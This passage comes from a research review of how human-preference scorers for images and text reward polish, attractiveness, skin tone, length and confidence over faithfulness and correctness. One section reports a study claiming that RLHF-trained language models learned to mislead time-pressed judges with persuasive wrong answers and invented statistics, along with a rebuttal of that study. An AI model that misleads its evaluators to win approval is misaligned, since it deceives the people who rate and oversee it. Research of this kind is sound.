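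HPSv3 also gave famous paintings low scores. With a factual caption of each painting as the prompt, Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73. Nano Banana's ordinary images averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, which puts the Munch about 2.3 standard deviations below the average and the Matisse about 3.5. The team also scored roughly 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset, and some scorers rated them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

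These scores are for images with different prompts, so a low score for *The Scream* doesn't mean that HPSv3 would choose a glossy alternative over it. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause of a low score hardly matters in practice, because training that rewards high scores would discourage these styles anyway. That is true only if the generator can produce a higher-scoring image for the same prompt. HPSv3's choices in the first experiment, where both images had the same prompt, suggest that the generator often could.

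### Generators tuned to human preferences

The same prompts can also test generators. Guo and colleagues asked a language model whether the image made from the unattractive prompt fitted that prompt better than the image made from the original caption. They counted even a slightly better fit as success.

| Generator | Tuning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for its family | 56.0% |
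| DanceFlux | Strongly tuned for aesthetic preference | 36.3% |
| PrefFlux | Tuned on preferences | 59.7% |
| Flux Krea | Tuned towards a less general taste | 78.3% |
| SDXL | Starting point for its family | 71.7% |
| Playground | Tuned for aesthetic preference | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for its family | 70.7% |
| The same, tuned with PickScore | Tuned on a human-preference scorer | 68.7% |
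| The same, tuned with GenEval | Tuned to follow instructions | 72.3% |
| Nano Banana | Separate commercial model | 99.0% |

The table shows mixed results for preference-tuned models, although the team says they generally do worst in each family. DanceFlux and Playground did clearly worse than their starting points. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and Flux Krea did much better. Flux Krea started from a less processed version of Flux, and the team thinks either this lighter tuning or its narrower taste preserved some flexibility.

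The drop of two points after tuning with PickScore could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). The pictures still became prettier. Their average HPSv3 score against the original caption rose from 6.5 to 10.7, and the language model also rated them higher on the qualities they were supposed to get wrong. The success rate does not reflect such changes as long as the image remains slightly closer to the request than the alternative does.

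DanceFlux shows the strongest effect. In another experiment, the team gave it an image that already had the requested flaws, along with the prompt asking for them. DanceFlux cleaned up the image, raising the image's HPSv3 score by 3.1 points, while Flux Krea raised it by 2.2. DanceFlux also had trouble with negative emotions. When BLIP was used to score how well the face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux got 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while Flux Dev got 0.51 and 0.50.

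Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea the same prompts for social criticism, on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship, and HPSv3 preferred DanceFlux's image in all 20 pairs. For one anti-war prompt, HPSv3 gave DanceFlux's clean and oddly warm picture 15.0, a higher score than it gave the images from any of the four other generators. The team did not score how critical each picture was, because they considered that too subjective, so readers have to judge that from the images.

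These comparisons show that image generators with strong aesthetic tuning can ignore unusual requests. They don't establish that the scorer is the cause, because the finished generators may differ in more than one way.

### What the LAION predictor treats as beautiful

Guo and colleagues' tests show that some scorers prefer conventional images, but the researchers use raters' guidelines to define what is conventional. Taylor and colleagues, who audited the LAION aesthetic predictor, instead describe convention by the kind of art that scores well.

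They scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5, the usual threshold for a high-quality image. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. No work from the museum's African, Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman collections reached the threshold. This may be partly because these departments hold many objects, and the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects whatever their origin.

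The WikiArt collection, which consists mostly of Western art, partly avoids that problem. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that score at least 6.5. About 5.9% of Realist works reach that score, compared with 0.5% of Cubist ones. None of the 479 works by Salvador Dalí or the 107 by Andy Warhol does.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, which fits its mostly photographic training data but is a little too narrow. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87), and the two artists with the most top-scoring works in the museum are Hokusai and Hiroshige, whose woodblock prints don't look like photographs. The favoured works show a recognisable scene, usually a landscape, a city or a person.

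The way LAION built the predictor may also explain a bias against negative emotions. Voters on the photo contest site rated each picture as an entry on a set theme. An earlier analysis of those votes found that entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. LAION trained the predictor on the average ratings without the themes, so it may have learned to give frightening pictures lower scores. Taylor and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test for it.

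The predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't weigh beauty against correctness. It will give a Cubist portrait a low score whether or not the user requested one. Whether that does harm depends on what developers combine the predictor with.

### Small changes to a single image

An audit of whole collections can't show which feature of an image changed the score. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed one feature at a time. Xu gradually lightened or darkened the skin in a photograph of a face and compared each version's score with that of the original.

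The LAION predictor and PickScore gave 210 real faces their highest scores at or near the original skin tone, and lower scores as the skin was made lighter or darker. Lightening or darkening the rest of the picture instead lowered the scores by a similar amount, so Xu interprets the effect as a preference for unaltered images rather than for a particular skin tone. This fits Taylor and colleagues' finding, though HPSv2 and ImageReward didn't show the same pattern.

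On generated faces, the LAION predictor seemed to favour darker skin strongly, but on real photographs it favoured lighter skin, by less than a sixth as much. HPSv2's preference also reversed between the two sets of images. An audit that uses only generated images can therefore get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong, which is a reason for caution about Guo and colleagues' generated pairs.

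### Sexualised images and changes of race

An image's score depends on more than lighting and finish. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the people in an image when an algorithm raises the image's score. They kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted its random starting noise, following the gradient of the score for 100 steps.

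The first set of prompts described people in everyday situations, such as a woman eating a pizza or riding a bike, with no request for sexual content or exposed skin. A separate classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after. With PickScore, the share of images it flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of exposed skin also rose, and PickScore had the largest effect of the scorers tested.

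To test race, the team used prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", which don't specify the person's appearance. They searched for starting noise that produced a person of a given race and gender, then raised the image's score. Afterwards, 89.2% of the non-White people appeared White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with plain CLIP.

Some of this may come from the method. The team had to search for noise that produced the intended person, and a few changes to it might be enough to return the generator to its default. But the method can't be the whole explanation, because the rates differ so much between scorers and because non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the algorithm lowered the score instead. Preference training isn't the only source either, since CLIP, a common base model, already shows some of the tendency, with a rate of 36.2%.

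Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored fixed sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward scored White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, women scored relatively higher in jobs that more American women hold. *Fidelity Preference* gives a reason to repeat these tests on real photographs, but it doesn't refute them. Lightening someone's skin is a much smaller change than altering their apparent race.

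A White doctor satisfies a request for a doctor as well as a Black doctor does, so most of these changes don't contradict the prompt. But they show that a higher score can reflect content unrelated to quality or the request. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) similarly reports that several human-preference scorers favour attractive faces. The rewarded content varies by scorer. PickScore increased sexual content most, while HPS and ImageReward changed race most.

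### Do image scorers penalise detail?

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the opposite complaint, that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to beautiful, richly detailed images. If so, developers would need to make scorers reward polish more.

Their argument starts from the fact that a short prompt can't describe everything in a picture. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and everything else, such as texture, atmosphere and background:

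$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$$

They then propose an approximation for the score that CLIP gives the pair:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)\bigr)}}$$

Extra detail appears only in the denominator, so it lowers the score. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that shows all 4 and adds 5 more gets 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. An image that shows all 4 and adds 12 gets 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. An image that shows only 2 of the 4 units and adds nothing gets 2/√(4 × 2), or 0.71, the highest score of the three. Training on such a score would push a good generator towards sparse pictures.

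The formula is the argument's weak point because CLIP's score is the cosine of the angle between two learned vectors, which need not behave like a ratio of amounts of information. The argument also assumes that CLIP's training keeps only the visual information that helps match captions. If so, much of the extra detail never reaches the image's vector and can't lower the score.

### What the team's own results show

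Ba and colleagues tested the claim with three images for each prompt. Two came from the Pick-a-Pic data, where a person had chosen one over the other. To make the third, they used language models to add details of style and atmosphere to the prompt, then generated an image from the longer version with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The table shows how often each scorer rated the third image above the one the person had chosen, and how often it ranked the original two in the same order as the person.

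| Scorer | Prefers the richer image | Agrees with the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (contrastive score) | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| BLIP (matching score) | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 77.8% | 50.9% |

A scorer that penalised detail should rate the richer image higher less than half the time. Only one of BLIP's two scores does this, at just under 50%. CLIP is close to 50%, while PickScore rates the richer image higher three times out of four, almost as often as the LAION predictor, which measures only how good an image looks.

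The team treats these figures as errors because it assumes that the richer image is always the right answer. It assumes this because it made the richer images with a better prompt and a newer generator. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 for compliance with the team's requirements, but the ranking doesn't come from people comparing the richer image with the previous winner. Some people would surely have preferred the simpler picture, so PickScore's 75.4% might be close to the human rate.

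It also explains why Ba and colleagues' own scorers reach 100%. Ba and colleagues trained them on sets built in the same way, in which the best image always came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so recognising that generator's style would be enough for a perfect score.

A fairer comparison in the same paper keeps the generator fixed. The team took 800 short prompts, expanded them, and gave both versions to each of six generators. Here are the average scores for three of the six, with short prompts first and expanded prompts second.

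| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.689 → 20.395 | 5.884 → 6.169 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 6.555 → 6.780 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

All the scorers that use the prompt, as well as HPSv2, gave the richer images lower average scores. This is the best support for the claim, but the drops are small for newer generators. If PickScore's preference formula uses these values, the drop of 0.022 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo corresponds to a preference of about 50.5% to 49.5%.

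The lower scores may also be partly deserved. An expanded prompt can lead the generator to add things the user didn't ask for or give less weight to what they did ask for. The team filtered out expansions that conflicted with the original prompt, but some images may still have left out things it asked for. The largest drops came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the generators, which probably had the most trouble with long prompts.

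If a scorer penalises detail, training an image generator with it should produce plainer pictures. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with several scorers. With CLIP, the generator collapsed, and its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. PickScore added unwanted polish instead of making the pictures plainer. The average score from the LAION predictor rose from 6.56 to 6.92, the highest of any version, and the team noticed more detail along with distorted colours. The GenEval score fell slightly, to 0.66.

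Ba and colleagues' evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that CLIP's score rises little for detail the prompt doesn't mention. Preference training increases the reward for such detail, and how much this reduces faithfulness to the prompt varies. PickScore usually scored the richer image higher when the prompt left the style open, but in Guo and colleagues' test it usually scored the ugly image higher when the prompt asked for ugliness. So a scorer can favour polish fairly strongly and still favour an unpolished image when the prompt explicitly requests one.

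## What human raters choose

A scorer that favours polish may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences. Guo and colleagues' tests couldn't show whether this was true for images because they included no human choices, but other studies have looked at the raters.

### What image raters had to do

Harvey Mannering and two colleagues at the University of Southampton compare the instructions given to raters for three sets of image preferences in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. HPD is the dataset used to train the HPS scorers.

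| Dataset | Scorer | What raters had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | Click the image they "personally prefer" |
| HPD | HPS series | Rank four images, considering "personal aesthetic appeal", match to the prompt and image quality |
| ImageRewardDB | ImageReward | Describe the images and rate their quality, then rank four by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |

Pick-a-Pic's instruction to raters doesn't mention the prompt, so a rater who chooses an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt has still followed the instruction. HPD's instruction combines personal taste with faithfulness to the prompt, and only ImageRewardDB's, of the three, leaves personal taste out.

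### Attractive faces

To test whether the wording matters, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. One version of the survey asked people to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

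The team told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. The main analysis used only those two because the team assumed that real photographs from one collection have about the same fidelity. For each participant, the team subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all the sets. If attractiveness had no bearing on the ranking, the averages would centre on zero.

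Participants ranked more attractive faces higher under both wordings (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The fidelity result matters more here because a plain face in a sharp photograph is no less faithful than a handsome one, whereas someone asked to rank by aesthetic preference can reasonably put the better-looking person first. The effect was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), which suggests that instructions can reduce the bias but not remove it. Participants also ranked faces they found trustworthy somewhat higher, while familiarity made no significant difference.

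The order of the questions weakens these results. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just put it first. This effect seems most likely under the aesthetic wording, where the two questions are nearly the same, so it could also explain part of the difference between the wordings.

### A simulated leaderboard

Image leaderboards such as LMArena turn visitors' choices between pairs of images into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard 10,000 times with their participants' rankings. They treated real photographs and generated faces as two competitors and chose which faces to include for each.

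With unattractive real faces against attractive generated ones, the generated team finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which means winning about 67% of matches by the standard Elo formula. With more attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones, the real team led by only 12 Elo points, or about 52% of matches. However, the average difference in attractiveness was also smaller in the second contest, at 9.8 points out of 100 compared with 33.8 in the first.

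The wording changed the outcome less than one might infer from the p-values. In the first contest, the generated team led by 131 points under the aesthetic wording and by 117 under the fidelity wording. In the second contest, where the real faces were more attractive, the generated team still finished 3 points ahead under the fidelity wording.

The real photographs therefore seem to have had little advantage over the generated images. Participants may have cared more about attractiveness than fidelity, or the generator may have been good enough that they saw little difference in fidelity. In the second case, the simulation shows that attractiveness decides close contests, but it is weaker evidence on whether attractiveness would outweigh an obvious flaw. The team presents the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

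### Forty edits to a face

If raters favour attractive faces, scorers trained on their choices should score those faces higher. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and used an image-editing network to vary 40 labelled attributes one at a time, such as "young", "wearing hat" or "attractive". They applied each edit at four strengths, which gave 16,000 images. Every scorer that takes a prompt received "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between each score and the strength of the edit.

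| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive, level with pointy nose | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in its top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in its top five |

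PickScore and HPSv2.1 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP. CLIP itself doesn't show the pattern, so preference training probably introduced it. The study also uses the LAION predictor as a control, but this is less convincing because that model was trained on human ratings too.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or make the person look younger, so the team checked HPSv3 on two collections of unedited photographs. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Attractiveness was also the strongest predictor by a wide margin in a regression on the 40 attributes.

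ImageReward is a partial exception. Its scores correlated less with attractiveness than those of the other four human-preference scorers, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each image. Such captions generally weakened the correlation for the other four without removing it. ImageReward's instructions to raters are a plausible reason, since they are the only ones that don't appeal to taste. But its base model, images and annotators also differ from those of the other scorers, and nobody has trained two scorers that differ only in their instructions to raters.

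Unlike these edits, another of the team's experiments set attractiveness against the prompt, which was "a photo of an unattractive face". Much as Abdel Magid and colleagues did, the team adjusted a generator's starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For PixArt-α, an open image generator, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The score therefore increased as the images moved away from the prompt. Fine-tuning two other generators, one with HPSv2.1 and one with PickScore, also made the faces more attractive, as well as younger and more often female.

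### Correcting the scores for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from finished scorers. They trained a separate network to predict a face's attractiveness A, then adjusted the original score S:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose the two constants to minimise

$$L = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero if the two are statistically independent. Only β₀ can change which of two images scores higher, because β₁ moves every score by the same amount.

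The team fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000. Across four scorers, correlations with attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

The correction removes most of the correlation. The team didn't test whether people would agree more with the corrected rankings, or whether the corrected scores identify better images. The stated aim is for attractiveness to count only when the user asks for it, but the formula leaves out the prompt, so it would take the same number of points from an attractive face whether or not the user had requested one.

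### Which qualities of an image count

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images made from the same prompt by 14 open generators. The raters compared each pair overall and on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, style, composition and whether the requested objects were present.

Aesthetics correlated strongly with the overall judgement, and the presence of the requested objects was the only one of the six qualities that did not. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care relatively little about this quality, which would fit the complaint that raters reward beauty over faithfulness to the prompt.

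That reading goes a little too far, because the overall judgement correlated strongly with composition (whether things are where the prompt put them) and anatomy, which are both forms of correctness. The result for objects may also be due to the images. If both generators usually draw the requested objects, raters can rarely choose between two images on that basis, even if they care about it a great deal.

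The same person gave all the ratings for a pair, so a good first impression could have raised every rating and inflated all the correlations, including the one with aesthetics. The use of AI researchers as raters seems to matter less, since college students who rated part of the data gave similar answers (correlations of 0.75 to 0.88).

### Votes for longer chatbot answers

For text, Chatbot Arena provides far more human choices than any laboratory study. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, normally ranked chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, with one strength β for each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

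$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Bigr)$$

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their total for that feature, then normalised. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens gives 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40. Each γ is a measure of how much the feature adds to an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for the chatbots' strengths.

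| Feature | All four features in the regression | Only Markdown features |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length affects raters' choices far more than formatting does. Lists seem important only when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then when the chatbots are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win 50.5% of the time.

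Even a 56% preference was enough to change the order of the 2024 leaderboard. With style controlled for, the leading model stayed first, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These findings are associations in votes, not experimental results. The regression controls for each chatbot's average quality but not for the quality of individual answers. If a chatbot's answers are longer when they are better informed, the longer ones will win for their content, but the regression will count those wins as an effect of length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The votes also don't record which answers were correct, so they can't show how often visitors chose a wrong one.

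Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes the latter result to some visitors who type requests such as "Roast me" and reward a chatbot that complies. If so, these voters, unlike HPSv3, rewarded an unpleasant output when the prompt asked for one.

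### Longer answers often contain more

Many people would object that choosing longer answers isn't a bias at all, because a longer answer often tells the reader more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make this argument precise by assuming that the quality of an answer z to a prompt x has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

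D is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse and doesn't depend on length. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. On this account, length helps only by adding information.

The tests mostly used GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with irrelevant text had about the same entropy as the originals and also lost. When GPT-4 wrote answers within set word limits, its win rate against its usual answers rose from 21% for answers under 200 words to 71% for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for 800 to 1,000 words.

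Because a language model's preferences can differ from people's, Hu and colleagues also had 25 technology professionals and researchers compare answers. The table shows how often they preferred the answers GPT-4 wrote under each of three instructions, first compared with its usual answers and then with answers in the same 200-word length range.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate against usual answers | Win rate against answers of similar length |
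|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching answers by length moved all three win rates about halfway back towards 50%. Length, or the information that comes with it, therefore seems to account for about half of each advantage or disadvantage, although answers in the same length band could still differ by up to 200 words.

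This is a good answer to the charge that people reward length for its own sake, but a much weaker one to the charge that they put polish above correctness. Entropy doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so an invented detail adds as much information mass as a real one. Because the formula adds the two parts, a long wrong answer with enough information can score higher than a short correct one.

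Hu and colleagues compared flawed answers with sound ones at similar levels of information, and varied the information without deliberately adding flaws. They didn't compare flawed answers that had more information with sound answers that had less. They also found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets, some of which rely on labels from language models. That pattern could come from useful detail, from detail that only looks useful, or from both. Telling these apart requires checking whether the answers are right.

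### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made that check in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to vary the tone, such as being cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

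| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the tones in opposite orders of accuracy. The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but fewer than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They also missed more places where an assertive answer misrepresented the user's request.

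The 300 answers covered five versions of the instructions, so the researchers' figures rest on a small sample, perhaps 50 to 60 answers for each tone. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Even so, the crowdworkers' figures move in the wrong direction, and a few disputed errors wouldn't change that.

Cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be false. Crowdworkers thought they had more errors, and Hosking and colleagues suggest this is because people take a confident statement to be true. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay per pair and typical hourly earnings imply that they spent less than three minutes on two answers, with a list of error types to check in each.

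An earlier part of the study measured how much errors affected people's overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One group marked the errors and another gave the scores, so a small penalty could mean that the second group didn't notice the errors, or that it noticed them and didn't mind. The experiment on tone makes the first explanation more likely. In the study of faces, by contrast, the photographs contained no errors to overlook.

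### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a larger effect. They trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model in training, and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after. On questions about long passages, each judge had three minutes to decide which of two options was right, while the model argued for one of them. After training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, but the models became hardly any more accurate. Some of the arguments the models made after training included invented statistics.

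Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't question the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

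The before-and-after comparison is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The judges' mistakes are still informative, because people accepted these wrong answers, however the models came to write them. Even before the training, the judges in this experiment were wrong 40.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes. Judges who can't check a claim have to rely mostly on how convincing it sounds.

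More careful rating may help. When Hosking and colleagues had people check an answer for listed errors before giving it an overall score, the scores followed the errors more closely. In the study of faces, people who took longer showed less attractiveness bias, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Developers could instruct raters to work more carefully, but a checklist only helps with errors that raters can find. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in the assertive answers even though they had a checklist.

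## How training enlarges a small preference for polish

In most preference data, the more polished answer wins only slightly more often than the plainer one, but scorers trained on that data can favour polish more strongly than the raters did. The clearest evidence concerns length, which *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured both in the data and in the resulting scores.

### Length in the data and in the score

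The team trained a scorer on each of three open datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical question sites. RLCD is synthetic, with preferred and rejected answers that a language model wrote under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful. The team then measured how closely the scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt.

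| Dataset | Longer answer wins in the data | Accuracy of the scorer | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A share of pairs and a correlation are in different units. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of ρ can be turned into the chance that the longer of two answers gets the higher score:

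$$P(\text{longer scores higher}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives about 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. The estimates are rough, partly because the eight answers may differ in length by more or less than the pairs in the data do. Still, each is higher than the share in its dataset, by 20 points for WebGPT and by 9 or 10 for Stack and RLCD.

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it follows length most closely. It is also the least accurate of the three models, only about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. So the strength of the preference in the data matters less than what else the model has learned to recognise.

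Newer chatbot data also contain imbalances of this size. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of conversations.

### How a weak cue decides the ranking

If a scorer can detect only length, and raters in its training data prefer the longer answer 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scorer gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. This corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points. But because the longer answer has the higher score in every pair, ranking answers by score puts the longer one first 100% of the time.

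Real scorers can also recognise correctness to some extent. Suppose that people always choose the correct answer, and that it happens to be the longer one 60% of the time. Length has no influence on their choices, but it does help to predict them. Suppose also that the scorer can tell which answer is correct 65% of the time. If the two cues make their mistakes independently, each deserves a weight equal to its log-odds, and the weights add up:

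$$w_{\text{length}} = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41 \qquad w_{\text{correctness}} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62$$

When the scorer compares a short correct answer with a longer wrong one and identifies which is correct, the correct answer leads by 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21 points at the usual gap in length. If the weight for length grows in proportion to the gap, doubling the gap gives the wrong answer 0.81 points for length, and it leads by 0.19.

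A scorer that can identify the correct answer 90% of the time gives correctness a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. Even when the length gap is twice the usual size, the correct answer leads by 1.39 points and has a predicted 80% chance of being preferred. The wrong answer would need more than five times the usual gap to win. The preference for length in the data is the same in both cases.

The example assumes that the cues are independent and that extra length always helps. Real cues are unlikely to be independent, since a scorer may mistake a long answer for a correct one, and training would then give the two cues different weights. A neural network can also learn that extra length stops helping beyond some point, especially if the data contain many pairs with large gaps in length.

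Singhal and colleagues found signs of this reliance on length by tracking each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together. When they were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the scorer was confidently wrong.

The team suspected that a small set of easy pairs was causing the scorer to rely on length, so they retrained it on about half the data, keeping pairs for which its predictions had been uncertain. The correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, so easy pairs are at most part of the explanation.

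The same problem is likely in mathematics, because checking a solution takes much more work than noticing how detailed it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scorers therefore use detail as a substitute for correctness.

### Adding biased pairs on purpose

Singhal and colleagues measured imbalances already in the data, while Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) created one in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

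They trained a scorer based on Llama 3 on each mixture, then tested it on 200 other pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased scorer should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the team removed any formatting, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Those pairs were enough to make the scorer choose the bold version almost nine times out of ten.

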